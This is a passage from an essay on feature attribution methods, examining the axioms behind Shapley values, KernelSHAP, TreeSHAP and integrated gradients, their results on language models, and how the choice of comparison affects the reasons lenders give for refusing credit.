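The main argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only rule that satisfies certain axioms. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual four as completeness (which game theorists call efficiency), symmetry, null player and additivity. In game theory, these axioms govern how players share a payoff. If the players are reasons, the axioms become claims about how much each reason weighed, and some of these claims are controversial.

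Completeness requires the shares to add up to the whole payoff. For reasons, the weights in a case must add up to the entire verdict, with no part belonging only to the considerations jointly. This conflicts with Campbell Brown's view that the whole is more fundamental than its parts. Tucker's embedded weights satisfy completeness in the promise example, since 0, 0 and −4 sum to −4.

Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who make the same difference to every group. Suppose a model gives helping a creature a score of 6 if the creature is sentient and would benefit, and 0 otherwise. Benefit and sentience are interchangeable in this model, so each gets 3. But on the view described earlier, the benefit is the reason and sentience is only an enabler. Symmetry implies that this distinction affects weight only if it affects the model's outputs.

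The null player axiom assigns a value of 0 to any player who never changes the payoff of a group by joining it. This seems right for most considerations, but reasons excluded by an exclusionary reason may be an exception. If your promise to consider only your daughter's interests is a fixed part of the situation, your enjoyment of coffee never affects what you should buy. That enjoyment therefore has a Shapley value of 0, although Raz would say that it keeps its full weight.

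Additivity requires that when we add the payoffs of two games with the same players, each player's share in the combined game is the sum of that player's shares in the separate games. The assistant's score is the sum of a moral part, 6P(1 − D), and a prudential part, −4C, so the axiom implies that the promise's overall weight is its moral weight plus its prudential weight. That seems harmless here, but the axiom has no bearing on verdicts that don't add up in this way.

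The proof that only one rule satisfies all four axioms breaks a game into simple pieces. Multiplying out the assistant's formula gives 6P − 6PD − 4C. In the piece 6P, the threat and the cost are null players, so the promise gets all 6. In the piece −4C, the cost gets −4. The piece −6PD is nonzero only when the promise and the threat are both present. The cost is a null player there, and by symmetry and completeness the promise and the threat get −3 each. Additivity then gives 6 − 3 = 3 for the promise, −3 for the threat and −4 for the cost. Any game breaks down into pieces like these, so only one answer satisfies the axioms. The even split of −6 follows from symmetry, and someone who thinks that a threat and a promise play different roles will probably object to it.

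### Computing the scores

Ablation takes only 21 runs of the model for 20 considerations. Calculating exact Shapley values requires the output for every combination, and 20 considerations have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that the general problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every model.

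The most direct shortcut is to average over a random sample of orders instead of all of them. The promise contributes 6 in half of the orders and 0 in the other half, so its exact average is 3. An average over 100 random orders will typically be off by about 0.3, and one over 400 orders by about 0.15. With 20 considerations, 1,000 random orders take about 19,000 runs, while the exact calculation takes about a million.

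KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in *A unified approach to interpreting model predictions*, estimates Shapley values with a regression. Each combination of considerations is a data point, and the regression finds one number per consideration so that the numbers for those present add up as closely as possible to the model's output. The fit must be exact when no considerations are present and when all of them are. Among the other combinations, those with very few or nearly all of the considerations get the most weight. With 20 considerations, a combination of one gets nearly 50,000 times as much weight as a combination of ten. Lundberg and Lee proved that with this weighting the best-fitting numbers are exactly the Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample of the combinations, and they found that it needed fewer model runs than sampling orders to reach similar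 accuracy.

The regression also shows how much the scores leave out. For the promise example, the fit is as follows.

| Present | Model's score | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Promise | 6 | 3 |
| Threat | 0 | −3 |
| Cost | −4 | −4 |
| Promise, threat | 0 | 0 |
| Promise, cost | 2 | −1 |
| Threat, cost | −4 | −7 |
| All three | −4 | −4 |

The sums are wrong by 3 in four of the eight cases. KernelSHAP gives the six partial combinations equal weight when there are three considerations, so no other set of scores that sums to −4 has a smaller total squared error. With a free promise and a cost, the assistant's score is 2 and it advises going. Someone who read 3 and −4 as the weights of the promise and the cost would expect it to advise staying at home. Shapley values describe the case they were computed for, and using them to predict what the model will do in another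 can go wrong even when the model and the calculation are simple.

TreeSHAP is a faster method for decision trees and tree ensembles. A decision tree reaches its output through a series of questions about the input, and a tree ensemble adds up or averages the outputs of many trees. TreeSHAP follows the branches of each tree instead of listing combinations of features, so its running time grows with the number of trees times the number of leaves times the square of the depth. For 100 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, that product is 80,000. TreeSHAP offers two ways of treating absent features. Its scores are exact for whichever one is chosen, but Sarpong and Commey point out that the two give different scores when features are correlated.

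Work on faster approximations continues. *PolySHAP* (2026) extends KernelSHAP's regression with terms for groups of features and gives more accurate estimates. It cites a recent benchmark in which KernelSHAP and sampling feature orders were still among the most accurate methods.

### From game theory to SHAP

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. He wanted to determine what a game is worth to someone who has to play it. He assumed that players cooperate and can transfer payoffs to one another, and derived the value from three axioms. One of these combined completeness with the null player condition, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

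Statisticians arrived at the same calculation independently. When two predictors overlap, as height and shoe size do in predicting body weight, whichever one enters a regression first gets most of the credit for explaining the variation. According to the online chapter *Shapley Explanations*, Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed in 1980 averaging each predictor's contribution over all orders of entry. William Kruskal made the idea better known in 1987, and in 1992 John Stufken pointed out that it was the Shapley value. Lipovetsky and Conklin largely reinvented the method in 2001, this time citing Shapley's axioms to support it.

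These methods explained how well a model fitted a whole dataset. In 2009 Štrumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Šikonja used Shapley values to explain single predictions, at first by training a separate model for every subset of features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko soon replaced the retraining with sampling. In 2017 Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods produced explanations of the same additive form, and that among explanations of this form only Shapley values had three properties they considered desirable. They called their version SHAP. For a linear model with independent features, a SHAP value equals Rousseeuw's prediction term.

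SHAP is now the usual choice for models that work on tables of data, such as credit records. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls Shapley values the de facto standard there, and *midr* (2025) describes the Python library shap as the most widely recognised implementation. *llmSHAP* (2025) applies the approach to language models. Rival methods include *ESENSC* (2026), which has its own axioms and avoids the exponential computation of Shapley values. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes SHAP as the best-known attribution tool but calls the most common definition of its scores flawed.

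### Do the axioms suit explanations?

Axioms that are reasonable for sharing money may be less reasonable for explaining a prediction. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, raise this objection mainly against additivity. They think the sum of two games doesn't mean much, and they quote a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein, who call the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

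Without additivity, other rules satisfy the remaining axioms. One gives nothing to null players and divides the total equally among everyone else, so the promise, the threat and the cost would each get −1.33. Kumar and colleagues accept that this rule would be useless for a linear model, and that additivity is therefore worth having there. But they argue that Shapley values are just as uninformative for models that aren't additive. Suppose a model multiplies three independent features, each with an average of 0. For the inputs 10, 0.1 and 2, the output is 2. Replacing any missing feature with its average makes the product 0, so only the last feature added changes the output. Each feature therefore gets a third of the output, 2/3, whatever its own value.

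They also show that scores can change when somebody describes the same facts differently. In the promise example, suppose the user's record mentions the threat in two fields that always agree, and the assistant disregards the promise if either field is 1. The assistant gives the same advice as before in every real case, but the promise now comes before both fields in only a third of the orders, so its Shapley value falls from 3 to 2, and each threat field gets −1. Ablation gives both threat fields 0, because removing one leaves the other in place. It would be odd if recording the threat twice made the promise matter less.

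A further objection is that people don't average over every possible comparison when they explain something. Kumar and colleagues give Peter Lipton's example of a beetle that grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations. Lipton thinks we prefer to cite the temperature because it was necessary and neither mutation was. If long wings count as 1, the Shapley values are 2/3 for the temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. This partly fits his view, but it still divides the credit among all three, which Kumar and colleagues consider at odds with how people choose explanations.

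A positive score also doesn't mean that more of the feature would help. In another of their examples, the output is 2 − (x − 1)², where x averages 0 and has a variance of 1. The average output is 0, so an applicant with x = 1 gets an output of 2, all of which is attributed to x. If the applicant raised x to 2, the output would fall to 1. This seems to me a problem for people who want advice from the scores, but it isn't an objection to using them as a measure of weight, since a reason can count in favour of something without more of it counting for more.

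Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, defend each of the axioms. They treat completeness as part of the question, because the aim was to divide up the whole difference in output. They consider null player and symmetry natural requirements. They describe attribution as a forced linearisation of the model, so it should at least preserve any linear structure the model already has, and additivity ensures this. Sums of models are also common in practice. For example, a tree ensemble is often a sum of trees, and additivity lets one score each tree separately and add the results.

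One can also weaken additivity or drop it. In *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, Neyman (1989) proved that the axioms still determine the answer if they apply only to the game in question, its subgames and the games formed by adding and subtracting these, so there is no need to compare the game with unrelated ones. Lundberg and Lee build on a 1985 result by Young and use a condition they call consistency, which requires that if a feature contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whatever other features are present, its score in the first model is at least as high. The equivalent claim about reasons is that if a consideration matters at least as much in one case as in another, against every background, it has at least as much weight in the first case. Even a holist could accept that, because it compares the consideration against the same background each time.

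These replies make a good case for the Shapley value once someone has defined the game. They do less to answer the objection about the threat that appears twice, which arises from the choice of players. Sundararajan and Najmi themselves emphasise that a single prediction has many Shapley values, because the axioms don't specify what counts as the model's output when some features are absent.

### Weighting the orders unequally

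Another response is to weight some orders more than others. The contributions sum to the output in every order, so they also do in any weighted average of orders. Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, describe the whole family of such averages, which game theorists call the Weber set. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) cites Weber's proof that these are exactly the rules that remain when one replaces symmetry with monotonicity, which roughly means that no player gets a negative share in a game where adding players never lowers the output.

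In the promise example, the scores depend only on how often the promise arrives before the threat.

| Weighting | Promise | Threat | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise always before threat | 6 | −6 | −4 |
| Threat always before promise | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| All orders equal | 3 | −3 | −4 |

These are the same three divisions of −4 that seemed defensible at the start. People who disagree about how much the promise weighed can be seen as disagreeing about the order.

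*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Feige and Rowat, 2019) suggests using causal knowledge to choose the order, with causes before their effects. Here the threat produced the promise, so the threat comes first and the promise gets 0, which is also its embedded weight. But this agreement is partly luck. Suppose you promise freely and your friend later releases you. The release is a disabler too, and a model could treat it just as the assistant treats the threat. Yet the promise came first, so the causal order gives it 6 and the release −6. Getting embedded weights in general requires putting conditions before the reasons they affect, and the model's outputs don't determine which considerations are conditions.

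Il Idrissi and colleagues think that completeness is the only axiom that really matters for explanation, and that choosing the right game matters more than choosing a rule for dividing it. If they are right, all three rows of the table are legitimate summaries of the model, and there is no special reason to treat 3 as the promise's weight. Giving every order the same probability favours none of them. That is a sensible default for someone who knows nothing about the considerations, but people usually know that a threat and a promise play different roles.

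Kwon and Zou's WeightedSHAP changes the weights differently. Interchangeable considerations still get the same score, but the method gives unequal weight to a consideration's contributions depending on how many others are already present. It can put more weight on adding alone, for example, or on ablation, and it learns from data which weights work best. The scores may then lose completeness. In the promise example, they sum to 2 if all the weight is on adding alone and to −10 if it is all on ablation. Kwon and Zou consider this acceptable because they want to rank features, and multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. The loss is more serious when comparing reasons on opposite sides of a choice, because the amounts matter as well.

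Part of their evidence that Shapley values can rank features wrongly comes from linear models with two correlated features. They count a feature as more influential if knowing it alone gives a closer estimate of the model's prediction. For some inputs, the less influential feature gets the larger Shapley value, and this happens for more inputs as the correlation rises. On several real datasets, the features WeightedSHAP ranked highest recovered the model's predictions better than those SHAP ranked highest.

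This test is reasonable for summarising a prediction with a few features, but it leaves much about the features' weights undetermined. In the promise example, the cost alone gives the full output of −4, and adding the threat doesn't change it. Any scores that rank the cost first and the threat second therefore pass perfectly, whatever smaller score they give the promise.

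## Integrated gradients

The Shapley value treats each consideration as either absent or present. But many inputs to a model come in degrees, such as an applicant's income or the brightness of a pixel. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, which uses the values in between. It moves every feature from its baseline value to its actual value at the same pace and tracks how much each one changes the output along the way.

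### How the method works

The slope of an output with respect to a feature is how fast the output changes as that feature increases and the other features stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one per feature, at a particular input. In a linear formula the slopes are the coefficients, but in most models they vary from one input to another.

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, give an example of why this matters. A firm buys a good abroad, and its spending is the amount times the price times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Dividing up the 86 by multiplying each change by its slope at the end gives 18 for the amount, 82.5 for the price and 30 for the exchange rate, which sum to 130.5. The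 total is too high because the slopes were lower at the start. For example, the slope for the amount rose from 1 × 1 = 1 to 12 × 1.5 = 18.

Integrated gradients use each feature's average slope over the whole path. The amount then gets 8.6, the price 62.3 and the exchange rate 15.1, which sum to 86. The formula is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here F is the model, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α is the fraction of the path covered. The slope of F with respect to feature i is ∂F/∂xᵢ, and the integral averages that slope over the path from α = 0 to α = 1. So a feature's score is its change from baseline to input times its average slope.

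The scores are complete because, in a very small step along the path, the output changes by almost exactly the sum of each feature's slope times its small change. Adding up all the steps gives the total change in the output and the sum of the scores, and the two match exactly as the steps shrink toward zero. A computer has to use finite steps, so its sum is slightly off. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) includes a proof that this discrepancy equals the error in the numerical integration, so the discrepancy is a useful check on the calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to get within 5%.

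### Saturation

A gradient taken only at the input can miss a consideration entirely. Take f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and an input of x = 2. The output rises steadily from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. A lender might score savings this way, with x = 1 as the amount it thinks sufficient. An applicant with twice that amount gets the full point for savings, but the gradient at x = 2 gives savings a score of 0, because slightly more or less money would not change the output.

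Along the path from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. The integrated gradients score is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, the whole output. This also seems right as a measure of weight. Someone deciding whether to cross a bridge may care a great deal about its strength without caring whether it could hold ten times their weight or eleven times.

### The promise example and Owen's result

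In the promise example, the slope of the score 6P(1 − D) − 4C is 6(1 − D) for the promise, −6P for the threat and −4 for the cost. The path starts from a baseline of no promise, no threat and no cost, and all three features equal α at each point along it.

| Fraction of the path (α) | Slope for promise | Slope for threat | Slope for cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | −4 |
| ¼ | 4.5 | −1.5 | −4 |
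| ½ | 3 | −3 | −4 |
| ¾ | 1.5 | −4.5 | −4 |
| 1 | 0 | −6 | −4 |
| Average | 3 | −3 | −4 |

Each feature changes by 1, so its score is its average slope. The slopes at the start are the effects of adding each consideration alone, and the slopes at the end are the ablation scores.

The Shapley values were also 3, −3 and −4. The explanation comes from *Multilinear Extensions of Games* (Owen, 1972). A game normally has payoffs only for groups of players. Owen extended it to a formula that gives the expected payoff when each player takes part independently with some probability. The assistant's formula already has this form. If there is a 50% chance of a promise and a 50% chance of a threat, the chance of a free promise is 25%, so the promise adds 1.5 on average, which matches the formula's 6 × ½ × ½.

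Suppose each consideration arrives at a random moment between 0 and 1. At moment α, each of the others has arrived with probability α, so a promise arriving then adds 6(1 − α) on average, which is its slope at that point. All orders of arrival are equally likely, so averaging over the moments gives the same result as averaging over the orders. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses this formula to compute exact Shapley values.

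The argument works when the model is a sum of products and no product repeats a feature. Sun and Sundararajan proved that the methods also agree if the model also has added terms that each depend on a single feature, and that for any other model they disagree for at least one combination of baseline and input.

Economists were using the same calculation well before 2017. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley developed it in 1974 for games with a continuum of players, and others applied it to sharing the cost of a joint project. Under Aumann–Shapley pricing, each user pays a price per unit equal to the average marginal cost as everyone's demand grows in proportion. If the cost depends only on total demand, users pay in proportion to what they use. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which two users want 5 units and 1 unit, and the cost is the cube of total demand, or 216. The users pay 180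 and 36 under Aumann–Shapley pricing, compared with 170 and 46 under Shapley values.

If we cut each feature into many tiny pieces and treat each piece as a player, the Shapley values of a feature's pieces add up to roughly its integrated gradients score. When the pieces are added in random order, all the features move from baseline to input at about the same rate, so the path is close to a straight line.

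### Two considerations that are both needed

Suppose a witness's report is worth only as much as the weaker of her eyesight and her honesty, min(x₁, x₂), and that her eyesight is 1 and her honesty is 3. Along the path from 0, eyesight is always the smaller of the two, so its slope is 1 and the slope for honesty is 0. Integrated gradients therefore give eyesight 1 and honesty 0. Shapley values give each ½, because neither is worth anything alone and whichever arrives second adds 1. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use the same function and numbers, think it is somewhat subjective which result to prefer. (Sundararajan and Najmi report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5 for a similar case with inputs of 5 and 1, but their own definition gives ½ and ½ there as well.)

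Integrated gradients identify the bottleneck, which is useful for knowing how to make the report more valuable, since better eyesight would help and more honesty wouldn't. But a score of 0, the same as her hair colour gets, is a poor measure of how much the witness's honesty mattered, because the report would be worthless without it. Equal shares seem closer to what people mean when they say that both considerations were needed. They don't show that one was stronger than the other, but the extra honesty made no difference to the output.

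The integrated gradients scores are also fragile here. If honesty were 1.01, eyesight would still get everything, but if it were 0.99, honesty would get everything. The scores depend on the scale too. Suppose the record contains the square root of the old honesty number, about 1.73, and the model squares it before comparing. Every witness's report has the same value as before, but the squared honesty number rises slowly at first and is the lower of the two for the first third of the path, so eyesight gets ⅔ and honesty ⅓.

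Shapley values don't have this problem. Sun and Sundararajan cite a proof that these values stay the same under any change of scale that preserves order. This is an advantage when the features are things like honesty or the seriousness of a promise, which have no natural unit.

### Paths and points halfway along them

Gradients can also be integrated along paths other than the straight line, and the scores can then differ. If the threat lags behind the promise, so that D = α² when P = α, the promise gets 4 and the threat gets −4. Depending on the path, the promise can get any score from 0 to 6, and the scores are complete in every case.

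Sundararajan and colleagues use axioms to narrow the choice of method. They cite a theorem by Eric Friedman that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity and implementation invariance and give a score of zero to features the model doesn't use. They then prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives interchangeable features equal scores. Shapley values also do this, but by averaging over many paths.

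Implementation invariance means that two models with the same output for every input must get the same scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that scores could otherwise reflect details of a network's architecture. The requirement is more controversial as a claim about reasons. Two people might make the same choice in every possible case, although one deliberates about a consideration and the other follows a rule. Someone could think that the consideration weighed only with the first person.

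The points along the path may also be meaningless. A user either promised or didn't, so P = ½ describes no real case. It can be read as a 50% chance of a promise only if the model's output there is the expected output. Suppose a developer replaces P with P² in the assistant's formula. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, the score is the same in all eight real cases. But the slope for the promise is now 12P(1 − D), which averages 2 along the path, so integrated gradients give the promise 2 and the threat −2. The Shapley values are still 3 and −3. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, 2026) gives a similar example, x₁ + x₁x₂², in which integrated gradients give x₂ two thirds of the joint term and Shapley values give it half.

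Banks face a version of this problem when they compare two runs of a loss forecast. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out that the runs may contain different loans or use different code, and that a manual adjustment may be a yes-or-no decision. There may therefore be no valid forecast halfway between the two runs.

A language model represents each token of its input (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called an embedding. The point halfway between a word's embedding and the baseline is usually not the embedding of any word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) replaces the straight line between them with a path that stays close to real words, and *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) picks real words near evenly spaced points on the line. But a sentence made of in-between words may mean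 something quite different from the original, so *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) changes one word at a time and keeps the rest fixed.

Training can also make the start of the path meaningful. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses a model trained to fill in masked tokens, which has therefore learned to treat the mask as missing information. However, its training still doesn't include blends of a mask and a word.

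Another difficulty is noise. Slopes in a neural network can change sharply between nearby inputs, and Sarpong and Commey note that long stretches where the slopes are close to zero can weaken the scores of important features. Guided Integrated Gradients avoids some of this by choosing a path that changes the features with small slopes first. It remains complete, but interchangeable features may no longer get equal scores. *FRInGe* (2026) lists several alternatives, including paths that follow the shape of the data. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) takes the shortest path under a measure of distance that depends on the model. A path that depends on the model in this way makes it harder to say what comparison a score expresses.

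### Results in language models

Recent experiments on language models have produced conflicting results about how well the method works. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to steer models' behaviour, found integrated gradients the most reliable of the gradient methods it tried, both for language models and for models that also process images.

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested several methods on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They deleted the tokens that a method ranked highest and measured the probability the model still gave to the correct next token. They also measured it with only those tokens kept. The total score is the second result minus the first, so higher is better.

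| Method | Factual statements | Reading comprehension | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Input × gradient | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

Integrated gradients did much better than the plain gradient and better than multiplying the gradient by the input. The new method Jantsch and colleagues propose beat them all.

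Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, got less favourable results from a similar deletion test on six smaller models and two tasks, predicting the last word of a passage and translating from German. Integrated gradients clearly beat input × gradient in only one of the twelve combinations of model and task, translation with Gemma-3 4B. The two methods scored within 0.01 of each other in five, and integrated gradients did clearly worse in the other six.

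Liu and colleagues trace the problem to the start of the path. At α = 0.01 the input is almost empty, unlike anything the model saw in training. Gradients there are large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, because these models tend to attend heavily to the start of a text whatever it contains. In one example, the model predicts that a person is a "liberal", apparently because the text mentions Columbia. The gradient at the actual input highlights "Columbia", but averaging gradients over the path shifts much of the credit to the early words.

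Part of the disagreement may be numerical. Liu and colleagues used 20 steps, while *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) found that Falcon, Llama and Mistral models needed about 500 for the sum to settle, and used 1,000 for a Qwen model. More steps would make the average more accurate but wouldn't make the almost empty inputs more meaningful.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) tested whether attribution methods credit the right part of a text in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. Each of their 2,000 examples joins an irrelevant story excerpt to a science passage that answers a question. Their measure subtracts the credit given to the story from the credit given to the relevant words in the science passage. Integrated gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on four models, so they gave more credit to the story than to the relevant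 words. Pramanik and colleagues report scores of 4.25 to 5.10 for their own method. These scores are puzzling because the credit in each example is supposed to sum to 1, so the sign of the results is probably more informative than their size.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested attribution to features inside a model instead of words. It trained a linear formula to read off a prediction from those features. Because the formula is linear, SHAP and integrated gradients give identical scores for it. When the features were altered directly, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.24 with the size of the effects and 0.03 with their direction, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was partly because the scores described one position in the text while the alterations affected every position. Even so, two methods can agree exactly about a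 formula and still be a poor guide to the effects of changing the model's internal features.

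## What it means for a consideration to be absent

Ablation, Shapley values and integrated gradients all compare the actual case with one in which something is missing. In the promise example, a missing promise is a 0 in the formula. Income is harder to remove, because an income of 0 describes an applicant who earns nothing, not an application that leaves income out. Whoever computes the scores has to choose a rule for what the model's output is when only some of the features are present. Researchers call this rule a value function, written v(S) in the Shapley formula.

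### Four ways to leave something out

Suppose a lender wants its model's output for an applicant's debt without her income. It could do any of the following:

- Replace her income with a fixed reference, such as 0 or the average income.
- Replace her income with the income of each of many other applicants in turn, and average the model's outputs. KernelSHAP does this.
- Find the applicants who have the same debt as she does, and average the model's outputs for them. The original definition of SHAP uses this conditional average.
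- Delete the words that mention her income, if the model reads text.

Sundararajan and Najmi compare Shapley values based on the first three options and find that the values can differ greatly. The axioms don't help choose between them.

A model can still draw conclusions about a consideration after the text describing it is deleted. If a user's message describes a promise made under threat and the sentence about the threat is deleted, the model will probably assume that the promise was made freely. Deletion then works like averaging over typical cases, except that nobody knows which cases the model treats as typical.

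### A refused applicant

Consider a lender that computes

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt,

with both amounts in thousands of dollars, and approves anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 20 scores 80 − 60 = 20, so the lender refuses her.

Because the formula is linear, ablation, Shapley values and integrated gradients all give a feature its coefficient times the difference between its value and the reference value, as in Rousseeuw's prediction terms. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) note in *Beyond Demographic Parity* that for Shapley values this always holds if the replacement values come from the whole population, and holds for the conditional average if the features are independent.

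The average income is 45 among all applicants and 60 among approved ones, and the average debt is 10 in both groups.

| Compared with | Income's score | Debt's score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 2 × (40 − 45) = −10 | −3 × (20 − 10) = −30 | −40 |
| Approved applicants | 2 × (40 − 60) = −40 | −3 × (20 − 10) = −30 | −70 |
| No income and no debt | 2 × (40 − 0) = 80 | −3 × (20 − 0) = −60 | 20 |

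Debt is the main reason for the refusal in the first row, and income is the main reason in the second. In the third, income counts strongly in her favour, which is also sensible, since earning $40,000 is some reason to lend. On that reading, the lender refused her because her income didn't outweigh her debt by enough to reach 50.

Merrick and Taly found a similar difference in a model trained on data from Lending Club, an American lending company. The model gave a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, which was enough for a refusal. When the borrower was compared with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.10 to the score, while credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00. When the borrower was compared with accepted applicants, the number of recently opened accounts contributed 0.11 and the other three contributed 0.02, 0.02 and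 0.03. Merrick and Taly think the second comparison is more appropriate, because a refused applicant wants to know what separated her from the people who got loans.

### Choosing the reasons for a refusal

American lenders face this choice whenever they explain a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which issues Regulation B, explains in its official commentary (*Comment for 1002.9*) that a lender must disclose the principal reasons. The Bureau doesn't require a particular number but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

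The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons a lender gives for denying credit. Both find the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, taken either over all applicants or over those whose total was "at or slightly above the minimum passing score". A lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

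For the refused applicant, the method that uses all applicants selects debt. Her debt took 60 points off her score, compared with 30 for the average applicant, and her income added 80, compared with 90. The other method's result depends on who narrowly passes. If narrow passers also have an average debt of 10, their average income must be about 40, since 2 × 40 − 3 × 10 = 50, and debt accounts for her whole shortfall of 30 points. But if their average debt is 20, their average income must be about 55, and income accounts for the whole shortfall.

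Neither method in the commentary compares the applicant with everyone the lender approved. That comparison makes income the main reason, so it disagrees with both methods when the applicants who narrowly passed have an average debt of 10. This lender could avoid the problem by listing both income and debt. When a lender uses dozens of features and has room for about four reasons, the choice of comparison can determine which reasons the applicant is told.

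These provisions remain in place in late 2026, although the CFPB has changed other parts of Regulation B. The changes took effect on July 21, 2026, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a Government Accountability Office report to Congress. The law firm Orrick's summary, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), says the rule removes provisions that supported liability for policies with discriminatory effects, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts some credit programs for disadvantaged groups. None of these three changes concerns how lenders choose reasons for a refusal. Two organisations sued over them on October 29, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

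On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular about refusal notices when lenders use complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The commentary's comment on choosing reasons mentions neither machine learning nor Shapley values.

### What an average can hide

Merrick and Taly proved that when replacement values come from a population, a feature's Shapley value is the average of its Shapley values against each member separately. So a score near 0 can mean that the feature hardly mattered in any comparison, or that it raised the output a lot in some comparisons and lowered it a lot in others.

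They found the second situation in a model of bicycle rentals, which predicted 210 rentals for a certain hour. The time of day had an average score of only 3 because its large positive and negative scores mostly cancelled out. It had the largest score, ignoring signs, in over 60% of the individual comparisons.

Using a small sample of the population adds further uncertainty. The score for the time of day, estimated with 100 randomly chosen reference cases, was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. At the time, the official KernelSHAP software warned users who supplied more than 100 reference cases.

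### True to the model or true to the data

The conditional average has a different problem, which appeared earlier in the example of a hiring model that recommends only men. Half of the applicants in that example are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. Merrick and Taly also consider a model that recommends only men who lift well. They compute scores for a man who lifts well under four value functions from existing methods.

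| Where the missing values come from | First model: male, lifting | Second model: male, lifting |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who match on the known features (SHAP) | 0.05, 0.05 | 0.03, 0.47 |
| All applicants (KernelSHAP) | 0.10, 0 | 0.05, 0.45 |
| All applicants, sampling each feature separately (QII) | 0.10, 0 | 0.08, 0.48 |
| All possible values, equally often (IME) | 0.50, 0 | 0.38, 0.38 |

Only the conditional average gives credit to lifting in the first model, which ignores it. The second model requires both features, but their scores in the first three rows are unequal because 90% of the applicants are men and only half lift well, so lifting does more to set this man apart. The unequal scores are useful for explaining why he did better than other applicants, but misleading as a measure of how much each requirement mattered to the model.

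IME gives the intuitive answer for both models, but it treats all possible values as equally likely, which can make the comparison irrelevant. Merrick and Taly used it on a model that predicts whether an adult earns over $50,000 a year. For a person with no capital gains, nearly all the credit went to that feature, with a score of −0.79. Over 90% of the people in the data also had no capital gains, but almost all of the randomly generated reference cases had some.

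The conditional average can give weight to a fact the model ignores. Suppose the refused applicant's file also records that she rents her home, which the model doesn't use. The average income is 35 among renters and 45 among all applicants, and debt is unrelated to income or renting. If we learn her income first, the expected points from income fall from 90 to 80, and learning that she rents changes nothing. If we first learn that she rents, the expected points fall from 90 to 70, and learning her income then raises them to 80. Averaging the two orders gives renting −10 and income 0. A lender that reported renting as a reason would break the rule that reasons must relate to factors it actually considered or scored.

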